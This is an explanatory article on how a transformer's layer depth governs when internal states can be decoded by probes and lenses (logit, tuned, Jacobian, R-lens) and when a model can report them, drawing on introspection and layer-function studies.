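# The depth at which a language model's internal states can be decoded and the depth at which it can report them

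## What does it mean to say that a state can be decoded, or reported, at a given layer?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, computing each piece through a series of processing steps called layers. Researchers can read internal states from these layers, such as whether the model treats a sentence as true, how likely its answer is to be right, or whether it is about to refuse a request. They can also ask the model about such states, and sometimes the state itself causes the model to answer correctly. Both kinds of evidence depend on depth. A classifier trained on layer 20 may detect a state that one trained on layer 5 misses, and a model may report a state that an experimenter plants at layer 40 but not the same state planted at layer 55. It is hard to determine how the two depths relate, mostly because "depth" means something different in each measurement.

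### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through its layers.

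Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier token positions. The MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron", a small feed-forward network) then transforms whatever is at that one position. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that the vector at one position after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention update}_\ell + \text{MLP update}_\ell$$

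This running sum is called the residual stream. Whatever layer 10 adds is still there at layer 40 unless a layer in between cancels it. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The model samples a token, appends it to the text and runs again. Each new token therefore requires one forward pass, which is a single run through all the layers.

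Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B has 64, so comparisons between them use relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the model's total number of layers. Layer 16 in the Llama model and layer 32 in the Qwen model both have a relative depth of 0.5.

In attention, each position computes a key and a value at every layer. The key governs how strongly later positions attend to it, and the value is the content they receive. The software stores both for as long as the conversation lasts, but a later token can read a layer's stored values only while it is passing through that same layer. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist explains this constraint for non-specialists in *information flow in transformers*. A later token can read the results of an earlier token's first few layers early on, when little processing has gone into them, but it can read the much richer results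 from near the top only when it has few layers left in which to use them.

Within the network, information moves up through the layers and forward through the text, never down. It can return to the first layer only when the model outputs a token, which then becomes input to the next pass. This tightly constrains self-reports. Suppose a state forms only at layer 50 of 60 while the model reads a sentence. When the model later answers a question about that state, it has at most ten layers to turn the state into an answer, however much text lies in between, unless it first writes something down.

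### Decodable, used and reportable

A state is decodable at a layer if an outside tool can recover it from the activations there. The usual tools are the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to predict a label such as true or false, and the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an earlier layer. Decodability concerns how easily the information can be extracted. In a deterministic model the input fixes every later activation, so, as *Before the Choice* (2026) points out, a hidden state holds no knowledge that the input lacked. When truth becomes decodable at layer 20, the layers below have rearranged what was already in the text into a form that a simple classifier can use. The classifier may also be using a property that only correlates with the label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, gives the example of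 word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. A probe that seems to detect one may be detecting the other.

A model uses a state on a task if changing the state changes what the model does on that task. To establish this, the experimenter has to intervene, either by removing the state or by patching, which means overwriting activations in one run with those from another.

A state is reportable if it can change what the model outputs about itself when asked, in a way that makes the output accurate. Reporting a state is one way of using it, so "used" will mean used for some purpose other than self-description.

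In practice, a state can have one of these three properties at a given layer and lack another. The clearest example of a difference between decodable and used comes from an image model. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count objects, then probed it and patched its activations at each layer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from the image patches that contained objects, yet patching activations at those positions changed the model's answer. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the same positions with over 90% accuracy, but patching them no longer changed the answer. Probing alone would therefore have placed the count in the wrong layers. The task was artificial (black squares and rectangles on a grid), and the difference may not be as clear-cut in language models.

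In language models, the difference between information that a probe can decode and information that the model uses is more a matter of degree. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a truth probe on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and broke the activations down into thousands of learned features. They then compared the features that the probe weighted most with those to which the model's "True" or "False" answer was most sensitive. Removing features that appeared on both lists flipped 13 to 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe-only features therefore had some effect on the model's answers, but most of the information they carried was useful only to the probe. Information can also remain unused as far as the final layer. In a test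 reported in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on that layer recovered the correct value 73.9% of the time on trials where the model gave the wrong one.

Whether a model can report a state is also separate from whether the state can be decoded and whether the model uses it. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that models can fail to correctly describe the mechanisms they use for calculations, in which case the state is used but not reportable. Lindsey also added a vector representing an unrelated word to the activations over a sentence. The model could often name the added word when asked what word it was thinking about, and it could still copy the sentence correctly when asked to repeat it, so the added state was reportable but did not affect the copying. In another experiment, a state was decodable but had almost no effect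 on the output. Lindsey told Claude Opus 4.1 to think about aquariums while writing out a sentence on something else, and a measurable trace of "aquariums" appeared in the model's middle layers but returned to baseline by the last layer.

A state that a model can report must be decodable somewhere, since the report has to come from some activation, but a probe at one particular place may still find very little. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a vector at one of ten token positions and asked the model which one. At the token where the model gives its answer, the activations for the ten cases largely overlapped until a single late layer (24 in Qwen3-4B, 17 in LLaMA-3.1-8B, 29 in Gemma-3-12B), where they abruptly separated. Before that layer, the information was present at the tokens around the injection but had not yet reached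 the answer token.

### Lindsey's four criteria

Reportability, as defined above, is a fairly modest property. Lindsey sets a higher bar for what he calls introspective awareness, with four criteria that later work, including that of Zou and colleagues, has taken over:

1. Accuracy: the model's description of its internal state must be correct.
2. Grounding: the description must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different description.
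3. Internality: the influence must run inside the network, and not through text that the model has already written and could read back.
4. Metacognitive representation: the model must internally register the fact that it is in the state before or while it reports it, instead of just translating the state into words.

A model that correctly describes itself as a transformer because its training taught it to say so meets the first criterion, accuracy, but fails the second, grounding. The fourth criterion excludes a subtler case. If a model is stimulated so that it is inclined to output "love" and is then asked what it is thinking about, it may well answer "I am thinking about love" without recognizing anything until the last word. Lindsey says that his experiments do not demonstrate the fourth criterion directly, but he offers indirect evidence for it. "Reportable" covers only accuracy and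 grounding.

### Three profiles

Plotting any of this against layer gives a profile, and the literature contains three kinds that are easy to confuse.

A decoding profile plots how well an outside instrument recovers a state at each layer. It shows where the information is present in accessible form, and it does not use the model's self-reports.

For an injection profile, the experimenter adds a concept vector (a direction in activation space that stands for a concept) at one layer, asks the model whether it detects anything, and repeats this for other layers. The plot shows how often the model reports the concept for each insertion layer. The profile measures whether the layers above each insertion point can still turn the added state into a statement.

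A report profile holds the state fixed and plots how clearly the model's upcoming answer, such as "yes", can be read at each layer of the token about to produce it. This shows at which layers the answer forms. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, measured one in the 64-layer Qwen model. They injected concepts across layers 21 to 42 earlier in the conversation and switched the injection off before asking, so that only the stored keys and values could carry a trace of it. The "yes" became readable from about layer 48, was clearest around layers 58 to 62 and faded sharply in the last two or three layers, so a report can form inside the network without appearing in the output.

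### Why the onsets cannot simply be subtracted

Subtracting the layer where one of the three curves begins from the layer where another begins does not reliably give the number of layers that the model needs to put a state into words. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements that show the problem in one model, the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B. The model was asked which of several sentences had received an injection. After an injection at layer 2, the right answer became readable gradually and levelled off at layer 20, about 18 layers later. If the model simply needed 18 layers, injections should work until about layer 13, but accuracy was at or below chance from layer 11 onwards. An injection at layer 11 still leaves some 20 layers above it, so a shortage of layers cannot fully explain the failure. The paper also reports that the network damps injected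 vectors as they travel upward, which presumably accounts for part of the gap.

The two curves also came from slightly different tests. The injection sweep used ten sentences and a range of strengths, while the readout used five sentences and one strength. The onset layer also depends on the accuracy threshold chosen. Readout accuracy was 28% at layer 4 (chance was 20%), 60% by layer 12 and 72% by layer 20, so the onset falls between layers 4 and 12 if the threshold is 50%, and after layer 12 if it is 70%.

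Prompts are another problem, because measuring the other two profiles requires asking the model a question, unlike measuring a decoding profile, and the question can change the state being measured. *Don't Ask* (2026), which studied models that rate their own states with a number, found that the rating question perturbed those states.

Concept injection puts a model in a situation that did not occur in its training, and Lindsey warns that it is unclear how the results translate to natural conditions. He also extracts each concept vector from the layer where he injects it, so the vector changes with depth, and a peak in the profile reflects both where the model represents concepts and how it processes them, as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* acknowledges.

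In an invented example, a model has 60 layers. A probe for the concept "bread", applied to the last token of sentences about bread, first exceeds 80% accuracy at layer 20 (relative depth 0.33). An experimenter also injects a bread vector at different layers and asks the model about it. The model reports the vector when it is injected anywhere from layer 30 to layer 45 (0.5 to 0.75). When the injection is fixed at layer 35, a logit lens on the answering token shows "yes" from layer 50 (0.83).

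The three curves don't establish that the concept exists from layer 20, becomes accessible to the model ten layers later, and takes thirty layers to reach words. An injection at layer 22 might fail because later layers cancel the vector, or because a strength that suits layer 35 is wrong for layer 22. Neither would show that the model can't access a naturally occurring "bread" at layer 22. The ten-layer gap also depends on the accuracy the experimenter requires of the probe. At 95%, the probe's onset might move to layer 28, which would reduce the gap to two layers. The thirty-layer figure is uncertain too, because the curves would be the same whether the answering token retrieved the natural state at layer 21 and processed it through the remaining layers, or retrieved it at layer 48 and needed only two more.

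The model still reports injections at layer 45, so the 15 layers above are enough, with that prompt and that strength, to turn an added vector into a statement. The lens reading that showed "yes" at layer 50 came from an injection at layer 35, so it doesn't show that five layers are enough. With an injection at layer 45, "yes" might not become readable until layer 56.

A fair comparison would use the same prompt, token positions and margin over chance for all the curves. It would also replace the added vector with a naturally occurring state. For example, an experimenter could take the residual stream from a run in which the model is confident, patch it one layer at a time into a run in which the model is not confident, and check at which depths the model's stated confidence changes to match.

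## How do probes and lenses read a layer, and how far can they be trusted?

A decoding profile depends on the instrument as well as the model. The main instruments here are the linear probe, the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens. All four start by multiplying a layer's activation vector by fixed numbers. They differ in where those numbers come from, so they can place the same concept at different depths.

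### The linear probe

To build a probe for truth, a researcher collects perhaps 2,000 sentences labelled true or false, runs each through the model, and saves the residual stream $h_\ell$ at one layer and one token position. Logistic regression then looks for a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ such that

$$P(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot h_\ell + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

is high for the true sentences and low for the false ones. The researcher measures accuracy on sentences held back from the fitting, then repeats the procedure at every layer with a fresh $w$ and $b$. Plotting the accuracies gives the decoding profile.

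The probe is itself trained, so it may learn the task instead of finding the answer in the model. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, enough for a linear classifier to fit almost any labelling of 2,000 points perfectly, even a random one. One check is to shuffle the labels and refit the probe. Accuracy on the held-back sentences should then fall to chance. If it doesn't, those sentences share something with the training set that they shouldn't.

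Shuffling does not detect probes that succeed by memorising words, so Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019. They gave every word a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. The language model's internal states should not encode these made-up labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised the label for each word. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task "selectivity". In ELMo, a language model older than most transformers, the first layer gave slightly better part-of-speech accuracy than the second, presumably because the identity of the word is easier to read there, but the second layer was much more selective. Any probe that succeeds in the early layers of a transformer may likewise be relying on memorised words.

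### Three lenses

A lens needs no labels, because it translates the activation into words from the model's own vocabulary. The oldest is the logit lens, which nostalgebraist proposed in 2020. It skips all the remaining layers:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

Here $W_U$ is the output matrix and "norm" is the rescaling the model applies just before it. The residual stream has the same number of dimensions at every layer, so the multiplication can be done at any layer, but the result is meaningful only if layer $\ell$ already uses the final layer's coordinates.

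Belrose and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with the tuned lens, which adds an affine map (a matrix and an offset) for each layer:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ until the lens's probabilities for the next token come as close as possible to the model's final ones.

The Jacobian lens measures its map instead of training it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the Jacobian, a table of derivatives. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives how far coordinate $i$ of the final residual stream moves per unit of a tiny nudge to coordinate $j$ at layer $\ell$. They compute this table for the effect of each position $t$ on itself and on all later positions $t'$, over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, and average:

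$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\ t \le t'}{\text{average}}\ \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

Here $L$ is the last layer. The lens multiplies the activation by this averaged table and then applies the same final steps as the other lenses:

$$\text{Jacobian lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Because the average includes later positions, the top words are those the activation tends to make the model say at some point, not only as the next word.

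### A worked example

A simple example has a residual stream with three coordinates and a vocabulary of three words, "Mars", "red" and "cat". At the final layer, the first coordinate is the score for "Mars", the second for "red" and the third for "cat", so the output matrix is the identity. The prompt asks for the colour of the fourth planet from the sun. At some middle layer, the activation is $h = (0, 1, 3)$. This layer stores "Mars" in the third coordinate, and a later layer moves it to the first. The second coordinate weakly indicates that the answer will be a colour. The example omits normalisation and offsets because it does not need them.

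The logit lens reads the scores straight off. "Cat" wins with 3, because the third coordinate means "cat" at the final layer.

For the Jacobian lens, suppose that a nudge to the third coordinate raises the final score of "Mars" by 1 in every prompt. In one prompt out of ten, where the question is about a planet's colour, it also raises "red" by 2. Over all prompts, the effect on "red" averages 0.2. A nudge to the second coordinate raises "red" by 1, and a nudge to the first raises "cat" by 1. Then

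$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.2 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Jh = (3,\ 1.6,\ 0)$$

and "Mars" wins, with a probability of about 77% after the softmax.

The tuned lens learns from what later layers usually do. They tend to compute a colour when the second coordinate is high, so training might raise that coordinate's weight for "red" from 1 to 4. The score for "red" is then $4 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 3 = 4.6$.

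| Lens | Mars | red | cat | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0 | 1 | 3 | cat |
| Jacobian lens | 3 | 1.6 | 0 | Mars |
| Tuned lens | 3 | 4.6 | 0 | red |

For this prompt, the model outputs "red", which scores $1 \times 1 + 2 \times 3 = 7$ against 3 for "Mars". The tuned lens predicts this output, the Jacobian lens finds the intermediate step, and the logit lens finds neither. "Red" therefore counts as decodable at this layer with the tuned lens but not with the other two.

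### The same disagreement in real models

Gurnee and colleagues found something very similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5 when they applied all three lenses to a prompt whose answer is the colour of Mars. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below 58% of the model's depth it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% onwards.

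That early "red" shows that an affine map could guess the answer from the activations at 38% depth. The information was therefore there in some form, but the model had not necessarily worked out the answer by then. Neel Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, explains the difference in terms of regression. A fitted map gives the best guess at what the final layer will contain, so it picks up everything that later layers usually compute from the present contents. A derivative measures only what a tiny increase in those contents would change, so it captures little of that later processing. The tuned lens had a worse problem in roughly the first third of the network. Its matrix was practically the identity there, and its advantage over the logit lens came from the offset $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input, so we can learn almost nothing about the prompt from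 its accuracy at those depths.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts where they knew which unspoken word the model should compute as an intermediate step. The Jacobian lens recovered these words best in all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest in two of them. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing in the sets built on poetry and on association. On multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the unspoken word disturbed the output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions. This is decent evidence that the Jacobian lens is the better tool for intermediate steps, although its inventors designed the test and used only single-token targets, which suit it. For predicting the next token, however, the tuned lens did best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens did worse than even the logit lens through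 most of the network.

Nanda, who leads a language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. He still expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, the lens works mainly on single tokens, like the older lenses, so it misses some concepts. "Blackmail" shows up in Claude as "black", and a state such as "unsure whether this sentence is true" has no token.

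### Is the Jacobian lens blind in early layers?

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the Jacobian lens returns mostly noise. Either those layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or they contain such content and the lens can't read it. Gurnee and colleagues leave the question open.

*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* offers evidence that the Jacobian lens is at least partly responsible. The R-lens is a Jacobian lens whose derivative calculation treats several nonlinear factors as constants, including the denominator in each normalisation step, so that less error builds up on the way down from the output. On the prompt "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the R-lens shows "basketball" at the token "Jordan" by layer 4, while the Jacobian lens doesn't show it until layer 20. At the token "sushi", the R-lens shows "Japan" by layer 2 and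 the Jacobian lens by layer 14.

The directions behind these early readings affect the models' answers. In all but two of the models, removing the R-lens directions from the first half of the layers reduced accuracy on multi-step questions more than removing the Jacobian-lens directions did. However, the experimenters used only 30 questions, and in the smallest models the R-lens recovered concepts no better than the Jacobian lens. The post concludes that it is "clearly false" that early layers lack verbalizable content. This does not yet show that models can report that content, because the examples are mostly simple associations, such as "Italy" at the token "Verona", and nobody asked the models to report them.

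### What the averaging favours

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give a mathematical reason for the early noise. Let $y$ be the average final-layer vector over the present and later positions. The best linear prediction of $y$ from $h$ has the slope

$$W^* = \text{Cov}(y,h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

If the activations follow a normal distribution, the averaged Jacobian exactly equals $W^*$, by Stein's lemma. Otherwise, the two differ. Any linear map also has some error because the layers above are not linear. In Qwen3-8B, both errors increased with distance from the output, so the lens is least reliable in early layers, whatever they contain.

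The normal distribution is a doubtful assumption. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that transformer activations have heavy tails and a few enormous values. The lens comparison on Claude points the same way, if loosely. If the averaged Jacobian were nearly a regression, one would expect it to skip ahead as the tuned lens does, and it mostly doesn't. (The tuned lens aims only at the next token, so the two targets aren't identical.)

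Ostrow and colleagues instead ask which directions survive the averaging. For a direction $v$ of length 1, they split the strength of the lens's response into three factors:

$$\lVert J_\ell v \rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

The first, $a(v)$, is the average size of the effect that a nudge along $v$ has on the final layer. The other two lie between 0 and 1. $\rho_\tau$ is high if the effect points the same way at different distances along the text, and $\rho_c$ is high if it does so in different contexts. In the worked example, the effect of "Mars" on "red" shrank from 2 to 0.2 because it occurred in only one context out of ten. The formula does not include how much of the variation in the activations a direction explains.

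To test this, they trained two-layer transformers on artificial sequences generated by three hidden variables and varied one factor at a time. The lens ranked the hidden variables in the predicted order in nearly every run. Nobody has yet shown the same in a full-sized language model. If the theory carries over, a layer can contain a strong state that a probe easily finds but the Jacobian lens barely detects, because the state's effect depends on context or changes from word to word, as is often the case with grammatical information. Failing to detect a state with the lens would then be weak evidence that the state has not yet formed.

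The average also depends heavily on a small share of position pairs, which Yan and colleagues found account for most of the total squared size of the Jacobians. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or to a close neighbour, and others involve a few positions that influence much of the text or are influenced by it. When they built the lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs, the expected intermediate concept appeared among the top ten words in an average of 22.1 layer-and-position cells, up from 18.7. With only the strongest 1%, the average fell to 16.5. They describe the work as unfinished, but it shows that a choice made while fitting the lens can noticeably change the decoding profile of the same model.

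### A failed replication on GPT-2

A self-described beginner fitted the Jacobian lens to GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million) and found it worse than the logit lens at almost every layer. The main test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 unseen prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one.

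The Jacobian lens was fitted on only 30 text sequences, compared with 1,000 in the original work. The small sample is probably not the main reason it lost, since refitting it on 150 sequences changed little, and on Claude ten prompts were enough for it to beat the other lenses at finding intermediate words. The choice of test matters more. The lens also came last at next-token prediction in Claude, so losing at it again doesn't contradict the original results. Its loss at predicting tokens one to five positions ahead is harder to dismiss, because its average deliberately includes later positions.

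The replication did not look for unspoken intermediate words, so it did not test the main claim. GPT-2 is also unusually well suited to the logit lens. In a separate small test on GPT-2 medium, adding a multiple of the identity matrix to $J_\ell$ improved next-token prediction at every layer, and at layer 12 the adjusted lens slightly outperformed the logit lens. This suggests that the information was present but the fitted matrix gave some directions too much weight. The replication does show that researchers can't assume the Jacobian lens will work better than the logit lens on a small model.

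### Where is the first decodable layer?

Even with a perfect instrument, the "first decodable layer" would depend on several choices, including the threshold, as with the readout accuracies in Llama-3.1-8B. For a lens, the threshold is usually a rank. For example, a word that ranks 30th at layer 15 and 8th at layer 20 becomes decodable at layer 15 if the threshold is the top 50, but at layer 20 if it is the top ten.

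A lens can also get a respectable average rank without reading anything from the layer, by always favouring frequent tokens. In the GPT-2 replication, setting all but the largest 1% of the entries in $J_\ell$ to zero made the Jacobian lens appear to win at 7 of 11 layers. But across the 60 prompts it produced only nine different top words, all common filler.

Searching over many layers also makes it more likely that a probe will pass a threshold by chance. A probe with no information, tested on 100 examples split evenly between two labels, reaches 60% accuracy about 3% of the time. If a researcher tries 60 layers and the results are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 60% is about 82%. The real figure is lower because neighbouring layers share most of their contents, but the first layer above the threshold can still be there by chance. When the goal is to report the best layer,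 choosing it on one set of examples and measuring its accuracy on another removes most of this bias. When the goal is to find the first layer where the information can be decoded, it also helps to require that several consecutive layers pass.

Probes and lenses also face tasks of different difficulty. The R-lens experiments used probes trained to distinguish ten concepts in a category, such as ten famous athletes. The first layer where the probes reached at least 99% accuracy served as a rough limit on how early a lens could succeed. Picking one athlete out of ten is much easier than ranking one word above a whole vocabulary, but 99% is a strict requirement. The limit did not hold for landmarks, where the R-lens succeeded at an earlier layer than the probes.

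Finally, the result depends on which token is read. In Nanda's account of the Michael Jordan prompt, the model looks up facts about Jordan at the token "Jordan", before the prompt mentions a sport. Attention moves "basketball" to the last token, "of", only in later layers. Profiles taken at "Jordan" and "of" could therefore place the same fact many layers apart in the same forward pass.

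## What does each stretch of layers do, and how many remain once a state has formed?

Once a state has formed at some layer, only the layers above it can turn it into a statement. What those layers normally do matters as much as how many there are, but is harder to establish. Twenty layers that only adjust the odds of the next word, for example, may be little help in answering a question about something the model processed earlier.

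### Four stages

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed that transformers go through four stages between the first layer and the last. They began by either deleting a layer, so that the residual stream skipped it, or swapping two neighbouring layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. The models retained 72 to 95% of their original next-token accuracy. Changes to the middle layers did the least harm, and swapping two of these layers did less harm than deleting one. Deleting or moving the first layer ruined every model's predictions, and swapping the last two layers did the same in some models.

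This contrast between the ends and the middle suggested that different stretches of layers do different things. Lad and colleagues tried to identify what each stretch does in 16 models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2), the largest with 6.9 billion parameters.

The first layers perform detokenization, which combines the pieces of a word, or the parts of a name, into one representation. In these layers, attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention block, put most of their weight on the last few tokens. In Pythia 2.8B, one early head carries information from the first pieces of a long word such as "refurbishments" to its last piece.

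In the next stage, feature engineering, the model computes what the words mean in context. Lad and colleagues trained linear probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle of the network and then fell. At those depths the logit lens still spread probability over many possible next tokens, so the word's meaning could be decoded before the model's prediction had narrowed.

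Prediction ensembling starts around the midpoint. Neurons (single units in the MLP blocks) that raise the scores of particular tokens become common there, and their density peaks at roughly 85% of the model's depth. They seem to work as a group. In GPT-2 XL, Lad and colleagues used probes on these neurons' activations to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes that combined several neurons did better than probes on single neurons, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction.

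Residual sharpening happens in roughly the last tenth of the network. In these layers, neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens outnumber those that raise them, and the next-token distribution narrows. Running each of five neighbouring layers twice made the model's predictions more confident if the layers came from the second half of the network.

Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries are approximate, that several stages may share a layer, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern. The deletion experiments also measure only damage to next-token prediction on ordinary text. Deleting a layer might leave those predictions unchanged but still impair the model's ability to answer a question about its own state.

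### How early do words form?

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, measured the first stage much more precisely. They split words that a model normally handles as one token and compared the late activations for the split and intact versions. Llama 2 7B recovered "poor" from "po" and "or" but largely failed to recover "error" from "err" and "or". They then copied activations from successful runs into failed ones, one component at a time, to find where the model combines the pieces.

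When two splits shared their last piece, as these do, the second layer's attention output closed 53% of the gap on its own. Nothing in the first layer closed any of it, which fits Lad and colleagues' view that the first layer mainly extends the initial lookup of each token. The second layer's MLP block then combined the incoming signal with the local piece. Longer words took more layers to reassemble, but not proportionally more. A word in six pieces was mostly reassembled by layer 6 of 32.

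Across twelve models from eight families, detokenization took place in the first 6 to 30% of the layers. The depth depended on how the model encodes token order. Models with rotary encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between two tokens, needed one to five layers. Models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position needed five to ten, and model size did not explain the difference.

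These results support the first of the four stages, but boundaries measured in one model don't always apply to another. GPT-2 uses learned absolute positions, so a boundary measured there is probably too deep for a Llama or Qwen model. The method also works only for words that have a single-token version. Rare names and technical terms usually don't, and they might take more layers to process.

### Building and refining

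The most important boundary for self-reports is near the middle, where the model seems to stop building new features and start preparing its output. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) looks for this boundary in Llama 3.1 70B by comparing each layer's update with the vector it modifies. An update that points the opposite way partly erases the vector's existing content, one that points the same way strengthens it, and one at right angles adds something new. For much of the first half of the layers, the updates tended to erase. Around the middle, they became smaller and switched abruptly to strengthening.

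Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time, but only at the earlier tokens of a text, and measured how much the computation at later tokens changed. Skipping a layer in the second half changed very little, except for a few layers at the very top. Yet the second-half layers mattered about as much as the lower ones for the token the model was predicting at that moment. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction and does not compute results for use at later tokens.

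The upper layers seem to write little that later tokens use. This would probably limit self-reports, because a model answers a question about an earlier state at a later token. The evidence is thin, though, because the main tests used ten grade-school maths problems and none asked the model about itself. Answering a question about an earlier state might use upper-layer information that solving a maths problem does not.

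Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied the same methods to the Qwen 2.5 family. In its 64-layer, 32-billion-parameter models, the switch from erasing to strengthening came at layers 42 to 46 (counting from zero), about 70% of the way up. By two measures based on the logit lens, the change came later, at layers 55 to 60 and 58 to 61. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the lens measures are somewhat unstable. In one 28-layer model, the same measure gave layer 1 on one set of problems and layers 20 and 24 on two others. The layer where refining begins is therefore only loosely defined, even within one model.

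Relative depth works fairly well for comparing models with different numbers of layers. The switch on the erasing-and-strengthening measure came at a similar fraction of the depth in small and large Qwen models. Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict the activations of a 48-layer Qwen model from those of a 28-layer one, and layers at the same relative depth matched best.

Neither group found that harder problems shift the work to higher layers. Csordás and colleagues varied the difficulty of maths problems and the number of facts that a question chained together. Hu and colleagues used tasks ranging from everyday language understanding to competition maths. If a model does the same work in the same layers regardless of difficulty, a hard question leaves about as many layers for a report as an easy one.

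But other models do seem to need depth for reasoning they don't write out. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), deeper transformers trained on controlled grade-school maths problems were more accurate, and a narrow 20-layer model did very well for its size. When Csordás and colleagues trained models from scratch on maths, later steps of a calculation used more layers. Training on general text may produce the fixed schedule, but the two lines of work differ in too many other ways to be sure.

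Some words become readable at much earlier layers than others. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens to track the token that each of four models would eventually predict. In two 32-layer models, words like "the" first reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20. For three-token answers to factual questions, Pythia 6.9B needed about 27 layers for the first token but 12 for the third. Gupta and colleagues take this as evidence that models use their depth flexibly. This conflicts with a fixed schedule less than it appears to, because they measured when the word became readable, while the other two groups mainly measured which layers still affected the computation. A word can be readable at layer 5 while later layers continue to refine the probability distribution.

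Gupta and colleagues' results fit less well with the second of the four stages, in which the model supposedly makes little progress towards the next token. On multiple-choice questions, they found the valid letters among the top-ranked tokens by the middle of the network. The tuned lens tends to predict what later layers will compute, which may explain part of this. In a test that needs no lens, they copied the activation at the answering token from a question about sentiment into the same layer of a run on a multiple-choice question. Pythia 6.9B still answered with a letter when they copied at an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied at a layer beyond the transition. By then the activation at the answering token already determined what kind of answer the model would give.

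Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, found no sharp stages when GPT-2 XL completed 330 English idioms. The logit lens's typical error in predicting the last word fell at nearly all of the 48 layers. Layers with quite different functions can still produce a smooth average, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, but the result is hard to reconcile with a long stretch of layers in which the prediction doesn't change.

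There is strong evidence that an early stretch of layers assembles words, and that the layers' behavior changes somewhere between half and three-quarters of the way up. There is less evidence for a separate final stage, although Csordás and colleagues saw the updates grow again in the last few layers. The early, middle and late regions that the Jacobian lens shows in Claude come from a different measurement, so their borders need not match these.

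### The depth budget

The number of layers available for a report follows from the architecture. The vector at position $t'$ after layer $k$ depends only on what layer $k-1$ left at that position and earlier ones:

$$h_k(t') = F_k\big(h_{k-1}(1),\ \ldots,\ h_{k-1}(t')\big)$$

Suppose a state first exists after layer $\ell$ at position $t$. The first computation that can depend on it is layer $\ell+1$, either at $t$ itself or, through attention, at any later position. Each further step that builds on the result takes another layer. In a model with $L$ layers, the longest chain of steps that starts from the state therefore has length

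$$R = L - \ell$$

The number of tokens between the state and the question does not appear in the formula.

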